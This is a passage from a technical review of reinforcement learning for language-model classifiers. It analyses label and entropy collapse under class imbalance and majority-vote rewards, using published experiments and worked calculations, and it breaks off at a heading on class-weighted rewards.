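But the nearly collapsed model also had the highest accuracy, which is what the reward measures. Its lead over the balanced model was only about 20 patients in 1,000, and each result comes from a single run, so chance could explain the difference. Still, nothing indicates that neglecting the rare class reduced the model's reward. The supervised classifier, which used the same base model with an ordinary classification layer, was no more accurate than always answering "not readmitted". This suggests that the discharge summaries contain too little information for frequent use of the rare label to improve accuracy. The evidence is weaker because Zhou and colleagues selected the classifier checkpoint by macro-F1 on validation data rather than by accuracy.

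A method without policy gradients may have had the same problem. GEPA, which rewrites a model's prompt and leaves its parameters unchanged, searched for a prompt for predicting readmission using only the correctness of each answer. The resulting prompt had a macro-F1 of 0.450 and a balanced accuracy of 0.499. These scores are consistent with predicting readmission for about 2% of patients. They are also consistent with near-random guessing that labels about half the patients "readmitted", but a search for correct answers would probably not keep a prompt that is wrong half the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute GEPA's weak result partly to its search not accounting for class imbalance.

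### Why the contract task escaped

The contract task has an even rarer class, at 11%, so imbalance alone does not produce collapse. The difference is probably how clearly the text determines the label. In one example, a contract requires the recipient to return all confidential information or certify its destruction, which plainly contradicts the statement being checked, that the recipient may keep some of it. When the text makes the answer this clear, the correct label is the best guess even if it is rare.

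A discharge summary rarely contains enough information to tell whether a patient will be readmitted. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier 80/20 example, a risk factor makes "readmitted" the better guess only if it is more than 3.5 times as common among patients who return as among those who don't. Many risk factors fall short of that ratio, but they could still help a hospital decide which patients to call.

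The difference between the tasks could also have other explanations. The contract runs used a small entropy bonus (coefficient 0.001), while the runs on the other tasks used none. Each configuration was run with a single random seed, and the significance tests that Zhou and colleagues describe compare the stages of their method rather than training with and without balancing. The contract model scored 0.006 higher without balancing, which is too small a difference to suggest that balancing hurts.

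In the readmission run, the chosen checkpoint scored a macro-F1 of 0.586 on the test set, below the starting model's 0.620. If Zhou and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation macro-F1, an early one should have scored close to 0.620. Either the model had already drifted by the first check, or the validation scores predicted the test scores poorly. A curve of label counts over training would show which explanation is right.

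### Balanced batches and swings between classes

Before the last stage, Zhou and colleagues ran eight rollouts on every training example to see how many groups would be useful.

| Task | All eight wrong | Mixed | All eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 5.3% | 18.8% | 75.8% |
| Paper reviews | 8.6% | 21.9% | 69.5% |
| Readmission | 14.6% | 28.5% | 57.0% |

On readmission, the counts imply that between 61% and 82% of all rollouts were correct. At that average success rate, roughly 80% or more of groups would be expected to be mixed, but only 28.5% were. The average success rate also greatly overstated the share of mixed groups in the mathematics experiments of Nie and colleagues.

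BD-GRPO chooses each batch of 16 examples in four steps:

1. It sets a quota for each class: eight examples each for two classes, or six, five and five for three.
2. It draws six times as many candidates as the quota from each class and generates eight rollouts for every candidate.
3. It discards the unanimous groups and fills each quota with the first remaining ones.
4. If a class has too few mixed groups, it fills the gap with random examples from that class.

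One update therefore takes 96 candidates and 768 rollouts. On the contract task, a class with a quota of five gets 30 candidates. If 18.8% of these produce mixed groups, the class averages 5.6 mixed groups, just above the quota. Some batches must fall short and include random examples, most of which are unanimous.

The order of the steps matters because a batch with balanced inputs can still give an unbalanced update. Suppose a batch contains eight returning patients and eight others, but five of the returning patients have mixed groups and only one of the others does. Five groups then push the model towards "readmitted" and one pushes it away from that label. The model becomes more likely to predict readmission for everyone because its parameters are shared across patients, though a later batch may reverse this.

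Zhou and colleagues report swings of this kind when they balanced the classes but did not filter the groups. The model alternated between overusing one class and another, which slowed training. They do not give label counts, so the size of the swings is unclear. The final scores without the filter were only slightly lower: 0.841 on contracts, 0.817 on paper reviews and 0.645 on readmission. Keeping the best checkpoint would hide much of the problem, because that checkpoint comes from a point in training when the model happens to use the classes well.

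With the filter, training reached its best balanced accuracy three to five times sooner, partly because rollouts can run in parallel but updates must run one after another. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the unfiltered runs had three times as many updates and a tighter limit on how far each update could raise a probability.

No run omitted both the filter and the balancing, so the experiment does not show what plain GRPO would do on readmission. The filter probably didn't cause the collapse, because removing unanimous groups leaves the average direction of the update almost unchanged. But it does fit about 3.5 times as many useful groups into each readmission batch, so plain GRPO would probably drift in the same direction more slowly.

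Training curves for the balanced runs show no collapse in entropy. On readmission, the entropy of the generated text fell from about 0.55 to 0.36, and on paper reviews it dipped and then rose to about 0.60. These curves measure uncertainty about the next token, and most of that uncertainty comes from the reasoning, so they are weak evidence about the labels.

### Bandit games in a prompt

In another experiment, reinforcement learning made language models use more of their options. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt described a room with 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons, each with a different average reward, and listed the model's earlier choices and their rewards. Each game had 50 turns, and on each turn the model wrote some reasoning and pressed a button. The experimenters measured action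 coverage, the share of buttons the model pressed at least once.

Before any training, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons in games with ten buttons, and the two larger models tried 65%. When the models did not write out their reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. They stopped trying new buttons after about ten steps because they settled on the best one they had found. In games with 20 buttons, the largest models tried only 45%.

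The smallest model also had a frequency bias, meaning that it tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in the prompt, even if that button gave poor rewards. When Schmied and colleagues filled the history with repeats of one button, the share of choices that repeated it reached 96% for the smallest model, compared with 14% for the largest. They suspect the bias comes from supervised pre-training. If so, a prompt full of examples with the same label could produce similar behaviour in a classifier that has had no reward training.

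They then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models with a PPO-style method for 30,000 updates. In the smallest model, coverage with ten buttons first fell and then rose to 12 percentage points above its starting value. Stopping after 10,000 updates would have suggested that reinforcement learning narrows the model's choices. When the history contained at most ten repeats, the share of choices that copied the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%. The bias remained stronger with longer runs of repeats. Coverage was 50% with ordinary reward training and 70% when the model received an extra reward of 1 for each untried button it chose. These results come from three random seeds.

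Exploration helps in these games because the model may find a better button, which it can then use for the remaining steps. A labelling task usually ends after one answer, so trying another label brings no later benefit on that example. The best button also changes from game to game, so no colour is always a good answer, whereas "not readmitted" is right for 78% of patients. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning does not always narrow a model's choices, but we can't conclude much from it about datasets with a large majority class.

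Schmied and colleagues also trained the smallest model to recommend films from a description of each user, a task closer to labelling. Training again reduced the reward that the model lost by choosing badly, but we cannot tell from this alone how evenly it recommended the available films.

The experimenters also asked the largest model to write out a standard exploration algorithm and follow it. The model worked out the right button 87% of the time, but even then it usually pressed the best button it had already tried. A classifier may likewise reason correctly and then give a label that doesn't follow from its reasoning, so reading the reasoning is not enough to check the label.

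### Findings in radiology reports

*Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found no evident collapse in a test with written radiology reports, and it gives unusually detailed scores from before and after training. The researchers trained three models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters to list which of 13 findings a report mentions. A report can have several findings or none. The models first had supervised training on 2,000 reports labelled by GPT-4o, then GRPO on the same reports.

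Before any training, the models often left labels out entirely. The published table covers ten findings for each of three models, and in 11 of these 30 combinations the prompted model gave the label to none of the 100 test reports. None of the three models used "support devices", the label for tubes and lines, although it was in the list of allowed labels and was correct for at least a quarter of the reports. Someone who saw the same counts only after reward training might have attributed the missing labels to the reward.

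The testing procedure may exaggerate the gaps. Wei and colleagues sampled five answers at a temperature of 0.1 and kept the findings selected by majority vote. The low temperature and the vote both suppress labels to which a model assigns a low probability. A label with a count of zero in this test might still be sampled and rewarded during training at a higher temperature.

The precision and recall figures also show how often the models used each label. For example, 33 of the test reports mentioned a lung opacity, and the models applied that label to the following numbers of reports.

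| Model | Prompt only | After supervised training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Phi-3 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

Supervised training got the models to use the label, and GRPO maintained or increased that use. All three models still applied it to at most about half as many reports as they should have. Across the 30 combinations of the three models and ten findings, GRPO raised recall in 22, left it unchanged in 5 and lowered it in 3, but never to zero.

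The reward helps to explain why. Most of it is the average of precision and recall for the report, and the rest is for correct formatting. Suppose a report has two findings and the model names one of them. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, for an average of 0.75. Adding the other correct finding raises the average to 1, and adding a wrong one lowers it to 0.5. Adding a label therefore raises the expected reward whenever the label is more likely than not to be correct. The model can also add a label without dropping another, unlike a classifier that must choose one label per input. The relevant words are usually in the report, so a rare finding can easily have a better than 50% chance of being correct.

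This is a weak test of whether training preserves rare labels. Some of the ten findings have only two or three positive reports, so Qwen's rise in recall for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) from 0.33 to 1 means that it identified three reports instead of one. Wei and colleagues also left the three rarest labels out of the table because there were too few examples of them. These labels, each found in about 1% of the training reports or fewer, are the most likely to disappear.

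The main results use micro-F1, which pools all the labels and so gives common ones more weight. A model could score well on micro-F1 without ever assigning a finding that occurs in 1% of reports. GRPO scored higher than supervised training on this measure in eight of nine combinations of model and test set.

### Skew from a teacher model

A model can also start reinforcement learning with a skew from the model that taught it. In the paper-review task, GPT-4.1 mini leaned towards "reject" on difficult papers, even with the rulebook. The conference had accepted 91% of the validation papers on which GPT-4.1 mini failed all four attempts.

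Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on reasoning that led to the correct label, which left out the training examples that its teacher had failed to label correctly. Repeating the remaining examples balanced the classes, but it could not teach the model to recognise difficult papers that deserved acceptance. At the start of reinforcement learning, all eight rollouts were wrong on 54% of the hard examples that had been left out, compared with 0.7% of the others. Because there were only two labels, the eight wrong rollouts for each of these examples all gave the same label.

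Such a skew doesn't show in the overall label count if the model wrongly accepts an equal number of other papers, so it would help to count labels separately for easy and hard examples. Balanced reinforcement learning raised the share of correct rollouts on the hard examples from about 8% to 23%, but most were still wrong.

### Chest X-rays

Diagnosing from an X-ray image is harder than finding a diagnosis in a written report. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model that accepts images, to choose from 14 labels. They used 2,000 examples with written reasoning for supervised training and another 1,000 for GRPO. They selected the examples so that each label appeared in at least 5% of them, which reduced label imbalance before training.

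In Berger and colleagues' early GRPO runs, entropy dropped sharply, outputs became repetitive and validation scores fell, which they describe as symptoms of mode collapse. They do not report label counts for these runs, so the repetition may have affected the reasoning, the labels or both. They then corrected for differences between the policy that generated the rollouts and the one being updated, limited the size of updates, and added a KL penalty towards the supervised model. The symptoms did not return, but the experiment does not show which change was responsible.

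On 518 images from the CheXpert dataset, GRPO raised macro-F1 from 0.282 to 0.346, but F1 rose for some labels and fell for others.

| Label | Original MedGemma | After supervised training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.748 | 0.161 | 0.743 |
| Pneumonia | 0.400 | 0.143 | 0.400 |
| Edema | 0.174 | 0.385 | 0.132 |
| Consolidation | 0.000 | 0.205 | 0.000 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.016 | 0.075 | 0.000 |
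| Pleural other | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Average of all 14 labels | 0.362 | 0.282 | 0.346 |

The two labels that GRPO seems to have lost, when only the last two columns are compared, were already at or near zero in the original model (first column). GRPO improved the average score and seems to have mostly returned the individual scores to the original model's pattern. Across all 14 labels, the GRPO model's F1 scores differ from the original model's by an average of 0.03, whereas the supervised model's differ by 0.15. A comparison of label use before and after training should therefore include the original model as well as the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started.

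An F1 score of zero also means only that the model never used the label correctly, and it may still have applied it to the wrong images. The same GRPO model had an F1 score of 0.178 for consolidation on 488 images from another dataset, NIH Chest X-ray, so it had not stopped using that label.

The gain on CheXpert did not carry over to the NIH images, where GRPO lowered macro-F1 from 0.299 to 0.243, the same as the original model's score. Berger and colleagues suggest that the reward taught the model the labelling conventions that the training data shares with CheXpert, at the expense of more general features. All nine labels in the NIH test had F1 scores above zero after GRPO, so the drop was not caused by labels disappearing. Pneumothorax rose from zero in the original model to 0.317.

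Berger and colleagues compared two reward functions. The simpler one measured the overlap between predicted and correct labels and required a fixed format. The other included a penalty if one label made up more than 70% of the last 100 predictions. The best validation macro-F1 was 0.258 with the simpler reward and 0.257 with the other. The two rewards differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the penalty was unnecessary.

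Both runs got worse with further training. With the simpler reward, macro-F1 had fallen to 0.242 by the last step, and average recall across labels had fallen from 0.328 to 0.279. With the other reward, macro-F1 had fallen to 0.232 and average recall from 0.311 to 0.271. Recall could have fallen because the model gradually stopped using some labels or because it made more mistakes across all of them. Counts of each predicted label at both checkpoints would distinguish these explanations.

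## When the model's own majority vote is the reward

Unlike the rewards discussed so far, majority-vote training doesn't require anyone to know the correct label. The model answers each input many times, and the trainer treats the most common answer as correct. Rollouts that match it earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Researchers often call this test-time reinforcement learning, because the unlabelled training questions can be the test questions themselves. It works when the model's most common answer is usually right, but it rewards the mistake whenever that answer is wrong.

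### The feedback loop in one example

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of 32 rollouts in which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. GRPO assigns these rollouts the following advantages:

| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular wrong answer | 18 | +0.88 | −0.67 |
| Correct answer | 10 | −1.13 | +1.48 |
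| Other wrong answers | 4 | −1.13 | −0.67 |

For a softmax policy with one logit per answer, probabilities equal to these shares and a step size of 1, one update raises the popular wrong answer from 56% to 73% and lowers the correct one from 31% to 17% (this report's calculation). The correct answer's chance of winning the next group's vote falls from about 5% to well under 0.1%. A second update moves the two probabilities to about 84% and 10%. Real training takes much smaller steps, but in the same direction.

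The loop stops only when all 32 rollouts agree, because a unanimous group gives GRPO no gradient. The penalty on a correct rollout is largest just before that point. If 31 rollouts give the same wrong answer and one is right, the correct rollout gets an advantage of −5.57, whereas true labels would give it +5.57.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO's extra weight on rare successes also causes trouble when the majority is weak. If the winning answer has 8 of 32 votes, each rollout that gave it gets an advantage of +1.73, about twice what it would get with 18 votes. The paper proposes giving positive rewards only when the leading answer has a large share of the votes and a clear margin over the second. This helps when the vote could easily have gone another way, but not when a large majority is wrong.

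### What more samples can fix

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two kinds of error for questions with two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a single rollout is correct. If $\rho$ is above one half, a large enough vote picks the correct answer, and the chance $V$ that $m$ rollouts pick the less likely one satisfies

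$$V\le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}.$$

If $\rho$ is below one half, the same bound applies to the chance that the vote is right. Going from 33 to 65 rollouts cuts the chance of a wrong vote from about 12% to 5% when $\rho=0.6$, but the same increase raises it from about 88% to 95% when $\rho=0.4$. Wang and colleagues conclude that the trainer generally can't tell which case applies without outside information.

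Their method therefore addresses only the sampling error, by making more cautious updates on questions with a fragmented vote. It equals or beats the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. They use direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but the analysis of the vote doesn't depend on that choice.

With more than two labels, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. *Label-free steering* (2026) bounds the chance of a wrong vote by $(K-1)e^{-G\Delta^2/2}$, where $K$ is the number of possible answers, $G$ the number of rollouts and $\Delta$ the correct answer's lead in probability over its nearest rival. With four labels and a lead of 0.2, the bound is below 2% for 256 rollouts, but for 32 rollouts it exceeds 1 and is uninformative. The bound also holds only if the correct answer is already the model's most common one.

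If training on one input didn't affect the others, training on a reliable vote would turn each input's most probable label into its only label. In the earlier example, the policy gives A a probability of 0.4 and three other labels 0.2 each on every input, so A wins the vote on most inputs and training would push the policy towards always answering A.

### The argument for one answer to everything

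*Don't Peek at the Answer* argues that majority-vote training leads a model to give the same answer to every problem. This is worse than giving the same answer in every rollout on one problem, because a model that does that may still give different answers to different problems.

The proof gives each possible answer $k$ a logit

$$\ell_k(x)=w_k\cdot h(x)+b_k,$$

where $h(x)$ is the network's internal representation of the input, and the weights $w_k$ and bias $b_k$ are the same for all inputs. It assumes GRPO with an odd group size or a fixed rule for ties, some continuing exploration, and a KL penalty too weak to outweigh the reward. It then proceeds in four steps:

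1. In any group that isn't unanimous, the update raises the bias of the winning answer, whether or not that answer is correct.
2. A higher bias makes the answer more likely on every input, so it wins more votes elsewhere. This is the step that needs shared parameters.
3. If every rollout on every input gives that answer, the gradient is zero. Close to that point, the rare dissenting answers get negative advantages, which pushes the policy back.
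4. The KL penalty adds up over tokens, so changing a short answer costs less than changing a long chain of reasoning. The collapse therefore concentrates on the answer.

The theorem shows only that a fully collapsed policy is locally stable, meaning that training returns to it after a small disturbance. It doesn't show that this outcome is inevitable, as the text claims. The third step applies equally to a perfect classifier, whose rollouts are also unanimous on every input, so we can't tell from local stability whether a given run will reach the collapsed policy or the perfect classifier.

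The second step is also limited because it holds the other logits fixed and assumes that one answer has already won more votes than its rivals across the batch. A's bias grows if A wins on most inputs, but if A and B each win on half by similar margins, their effects on the shared biases cancel. The argument is therefore better read as explaining how an existing skew grows, much like the interference between inputs that share a bias under true rewards.

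### Evidence of a global collapse, and a remedy

Global collapse occurred in the experiments. The researchers trained three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. In the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of rollouts with the answer "1" approached 100%, although "1" was correct for only about 2.4% of problems. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, the same as answering "1" to every problem, while the training reward rose from 1.35 to nearly its maximum of 2.

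In one printed example, the model correctly calculates that two numbers add up to −5/3 and then gives the answer as 1. This is consistent with measurements of drift from the original model, which show that the answer tokens changed sharply during training and the reasoning tokens much less. A 14-billion-parameter model did better. Its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%, still far above what a constant answer would score.

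The proposed remedy, OM-GRPO, still computes the reward from the answers but leaves the answer tokens out of the update, so training can increase agreement only by changing what the model writes before the answer. It also replaces the all-or-nothing reward with the fraction of the group that gave the same answer, and refines that fraction by having the model compare pairs of its own solutions.

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
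|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| OM-GRPO | 35.2% | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| True labels | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

The scores in the table are averages over nine benchmarks. The majority-vote scores come from the best checkpoint before any late collapse, so the table understates the difference at the end of training. Removing only the masking brought the collapse back. Training was also stable when answer tokens received a quarter of their usual gradient, but accuracy declined slowly at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters. Accuracy fell faster as the gradient on answer tokens increased, which is good evidence that direct updates on the answer cause the failure.

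The accompanying proof does not fully support its conclusion. Reasoning and answer tokens share the network's parameters, so updates on the reasoning can still shift the answer. A model could also learn to write reasoning that always ends in the same label. The proof relies on the KL penalty to discourage this, but the penalty is smaller when the reasoning is short, as it may be for a simple labelling task. If the model outputs only a label, masking the label leaves no tokens to train on.

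### Correct answers that disappear

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through majority-vote training. They used three models and four sets of mathematics problems, with 64 rollouts per vote. A problem counted as degraded if the model initially got it right in at least half its rollouts and that share later fell by more than 20 percentage points. It counted as learned if the share rose from under 15% to at least 50%. In the main analysis, 21.6% of problems degraded and 0.7% were learned.

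The losses depended heavily on the model, as the results on the MATH-500 problems show.

| Model | Degraded | Learned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

The ratio of degraded to learned problems exaggerates the harm. Under these definitions, a rise from 30% to 100% doesn't count as learning, while a fall from 90% to 65% counts as both "degraded" and "stable always right". The Llama row is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. Given the average change that Lin and colleagues report for each category, final accuracy could be at most about 31%, not 52.1%. The two measurements may have used different sampling settings, but the 53.8% should still be treated with caution.

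On problems that the Llama model got worse at or never solved, the correct answer won the vote in about 58% of early steps but almost never by the last third of training. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the extinction window. They track it through the flip rate, the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate can be computed without labels, but it falls whether the model settles on a correct answer or a wrong one.

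Sampling error can't easily explain why answers with a clear lead disappear. If 70% of rollouts are correct, a majority vote over 64 rollouts picks a wrong answer less than 1% of the time. Updates on other problems are a likelier cause, which would mean that shared parameters matter even when the model doesn't end up giving the same answer to every problem.

The proposed remedy, TTRL-Guard, shrinks the reward while the most-voted answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips many updates on problems that were once contested but have settled. On MATH-500, it reduced the Llama model's degraded share from 53.8% to 24.0%. It raised average accuracy over the four benchmarks by 2 to 5 points compared with plain majority voting, depending on the model.

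### Correcting the vote with outside information

Because a wrong majority can look the same as a right one, several research groups use evidence from outside the vote. Shen and colleagues train a second language model to judge whether a solution is correct, using a small set of problems with known answers. This model checks the most common answer first, then the runner-up if it rejects the first. If it rejects both, every rollout gets zero reward and the group has no effect on training. In the group of 32 rollouts, rejecting the answer that 18 gave and accepting the correct answer that 10 gave would restore the correct answer's advantage of +1.48.

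When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the plain vote, 29% of the rewarded rollouts were wrong, compared with 3% with the checker. For Qwen3-1.7B on 40 competition problems, average accuracy over three seeds was 55.4% with the vote, 60.0% with the checker and 64.7% with true labels. Training the checker matters, since an untrained one gave lower accuracy than the plain vote on another set of 30 problems (19.0% against 20.2%).

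*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead weights votes by the results of an external tool. This suits problems with checkable calculations better than judgements such as whether a text is sarcastic. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) obtains true labels for selected training problems. Its "oracle" selection substantially reduced collapse, but it relies on knowing which votes are wrong, so the result shows how much good selection could help and does not provide a ready-to-use method.

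### From mathematics answers to fixed labels

Most of this evidence comes from open-ended mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another, which limits the harm from a wrong vote. If a wrong answer wins with 6 of 32 rollouts and the other 26 are wrong in different ways, those 26 still correctly receive zero. Shen and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" effect. With only two labels, however, a wrong vote gives every rollout the wrong reward. Guesses also agree more often when there are few labels, so training reinforces a majority label even when the model is only guessing.

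Some remedies are also less effective with only two labels. In the group of 32, rewarding each answer by its share of the votes would shrink the correct answer's penalty, moving its advantage from −1.13 to −0.57. With two labels, GRPO's normalisation gives that reward the same advantages as the ordinary majority vote. Checking the winning label becomes more useful, however, because rejecting one of two labels identifies the other as correct.

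A fixed label set also changes the risk of global collapse. In mathematics, most answers are right for only a few problems, so no other answer is rewarded often enough across the dataset to offset a common one such as "1". In a balanced classification task, each label wins the vote on many inputs, which keeps any one label from taking over. A skewed starting model removes that balance. For the Bengali comment task, Pramanik and colleagues collected labels from four commercial models, which labelled 95.4% of comments "No" for hatefulness and 65.3% "Neutral" for sentiment. If a model's rollouts were skewed in the same way, a majority vote would reward the skew.

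*TTRV* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of training to classification on eight image-recognition datasets. Each answer's reward was its share of the rollouts, plus a term that favoured agreement within the group. As defined, that term is the same for every rollout in a group, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Accuracy rose by an average of 24.6%, and by 42.3% on ImageNet after training on 20 images.

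Those 20 images covered at most 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so accuracy would have fallen if the model had quickly started giving the rewarded labels to all other images. The result is evidence against an immediate global collapse, but the training was too brief to rule out a later one, and average accuracy can hide the loss of a few classes. Part of the gain may also have come from more consistent wording. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that on questions about images, agreement rewards helped largely by standardising how models phrased their answers, not by correcting the content. Standardised phrasing would do little for a classifier that already outputs exact label names.

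## What prevents or reverses collapse

A remedy works only if it addresses what caused the collapse. More exploration can help a policy that has stopped sampling the correct label, but it won't help one that already earns the highest possible reward by always giving the majority label.

### Entropy bonuses

The usual way to keep a policy from becoming certain too early is to add $\tau H(\pi)$, a bonus for its entropy on each input, to the reward. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, give the effect of each logit on this entropy:

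$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a}=\pi(a)\left(\ln\frac1{\pi(a)}-H\right).$$

The bonus therefore raises the probability of unlikely labels and lowers that of likely ones, whether or not they are correct. The table shows the effect of adding a bonus with $\tau=0.1$ to the earlier example, in which the policy assigns 90% probability to a wrong label.

| Label | Probability | Reward gradient | Entropy bonus | Total |
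|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.90 | −0.0090 | −0.0270 | −0.0360 |
| B (wrong) | 0.07 | −0.0007 | +0.0158 | +0.0151 |
| C (wrong) | 0.02 | −0.0002 | +0.0070 | +0.0068 |
| D (correct) | 0.01 | +0.0099 | +0.0042 | +0.0141 |

A's logit now falls four times as fast, but the wrong label B gains slightly more than D. The bonus also contains the factor $\pi(a)$, so it shrinks along with the reward gradient and is better at preventing certainty than at reversing it. If the correct label has a probability of 0.0001 and a single wrong label has the rest, the bonus only about doubles the speed of recovery.

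An entropy bonus on each input also can't make the policy use different labels for different inputs, because a perfect classifier and a constant policy both get a bonus of zero. A bonus on the marginal label distribution, $\lambda H(A)$, targets label collapse more directly. Its gradient acts like an extra reward of $\lambda\ln(1/q(a))$ for using label $a$, where $q(a)$ is the label's share of all outputs. With $\lambda=0.1$, the extra reward is 0.46 for a label that makes up 1% of outputs and 0.003 for one that makes up 97%. This extra reward is the same on every input, so the policy still needs the ordinary reward to learn which inputs should get the rare label.

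This bonus is wrong when the true classes are uneven, because it favours equal use of all labels. Suppose A is correct for 80% of inputs and B for 20%, and the policy uses them in those proportions. The bonus for B then exceeds the bonus for A by $\lambda\ln 4$, or $1.39\lambda$. On an input where A is certainly correct, the ordinary reward outweighs this difference for any $\lambda$ below 0.72. On an input where A is correct with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45, any $\lambda$ above 0.07 gives B the higher total reward.

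If the true shares $s_a$ are known, a penalty of $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,s)$ avoids this bias. It acts like an extra reward of $\lambda\ln(s_a/q(a))$, which is zero when the policy uses each label at its true share. However, the penalty is also zero for a policy that ignores its inputs and picks labels at random in the true proportions, such as A 80% of the time if that is A's true share. Both versions need an estimate of $q$ from many inputs, because a batch of 16 is too small to estimate a 1% share. The case for them rests on these calculations. The closest experiment is the chest X-ray reward with a penalty for overused labels, which did no better than a simpler reward.

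### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

Recent work on entropy control mostly uses mathematics problems. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, and its average token entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. They compared several remedies on six benchmarks.

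| Method | Average accuracy | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus (coefficient 0.01) | 47.8% | Grew out of control after about 400 steps |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | Collapsed |
| Entropy flow optimisation | 52.4% | Stable |

The entropy bonus improved accuracy, but making only one update per batch improved it more, even though entropy still collapsed. The single-update runs also had a learning rate 2.8 times as high, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of updates.

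On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts was 50.1% with the bonus and 59.8% with plain GRPO. This suggests the bonus added variety without adding correct solutions. The exact size of the gap is doubtful, because the reported share with the bonus falls from 46.9% with 8 attempts to 43.9% with 16, which is impossible if both figures come from the same set of answers.

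The entropy flow method estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy. It multiplies the updates that raise entropy by $1+\lambda$ and those that lower it by $1-\lambda$, choosing $\lambda$ so that the two effects cancel. For example, if the estimated decreases add up to 3 and the increases to 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and both become 1.5. The method rescales the reward updates and, unlike an entropy bonus, doesn't add a separate goal. Xu and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by its scores on the test benchmarks, so all the accuracies they report are probably somewhat too high.

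Yu, Li and Wu (2026) conclude in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that higher overall entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for better results. They compared six training methods on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 71.8% for GRPO. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the one with the highest average accuracy had one of the lowest final entropies.

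The results better support the claim that high entropy is unnecessary for accuracy than the claim that the two are unrelated. Each method had one run per model size, and most of the benchmarks appear to contain only 30 or 40 problems, so a few lucky answers could change the ranking of the methods. GTPO also solved the smallest share of MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts, at 89.6% for the larger model, compared with 94.8% before training. Its low entropy may have reduced the variety of its answers more than its single-attempt accuracy.

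To explain why overall entropy is a poor guide, Yu and colleagues split it by reward. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer $Y$, and $R$ is the 0/1 reward, then

$$H(Y)=H(R)+p\,H(Y\mid R=1)+(1-p)\,H(Y\mid R=0).$$

The middle term is the variety among correct answers, which is often worth keeping in mathematics. It is always zero for a classifier that outputs only a label and has one correct label per input. If the correct label has a probability of 0.7 and three wrong ones have 0.1 each, the entropy is 1.36 bits, of which 0.88 comes from uncertainty about being right and 0.48 from the spread among wrong labels. A finished classifier needs neither, but during training some uncertainty is still useful on inputs that the policy gets wrong, because it has to sample the correct label.

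Entropy control may also fail to prevent other problems. One of the 7-billion-parameter runs used Clip-Cov, a method that limits the updates most responsible for lowering entropy. Its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. The model had begun writing until it reached the length limit, and the share of outputs with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every rollout then failed, so most updates had no differences in reward for the model to learn from.

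*STARE* uses a target to avoid runaway entropy. When average entropy drops below the target, it gives extra weight to surprising tokens in correct rollouts, and otherwise it leaves GRPO unchanged. Luo and colleagues report stable training over thousands of steps and, on two competition sets, accuracy 4% to 8% higher than that of DAPO (a 2025 variant of GRPO) and other methods. They also prove that a small extra weight is enough to stop entropy from falling, but the proof relies on long outputs, so it does not cover one-token labels. A fixed target is also awkward for such labels, since holding a two-label classifier at 0.3 nats means leaving about 9% of the probability on the less likely label.

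### Rewards weighted by class

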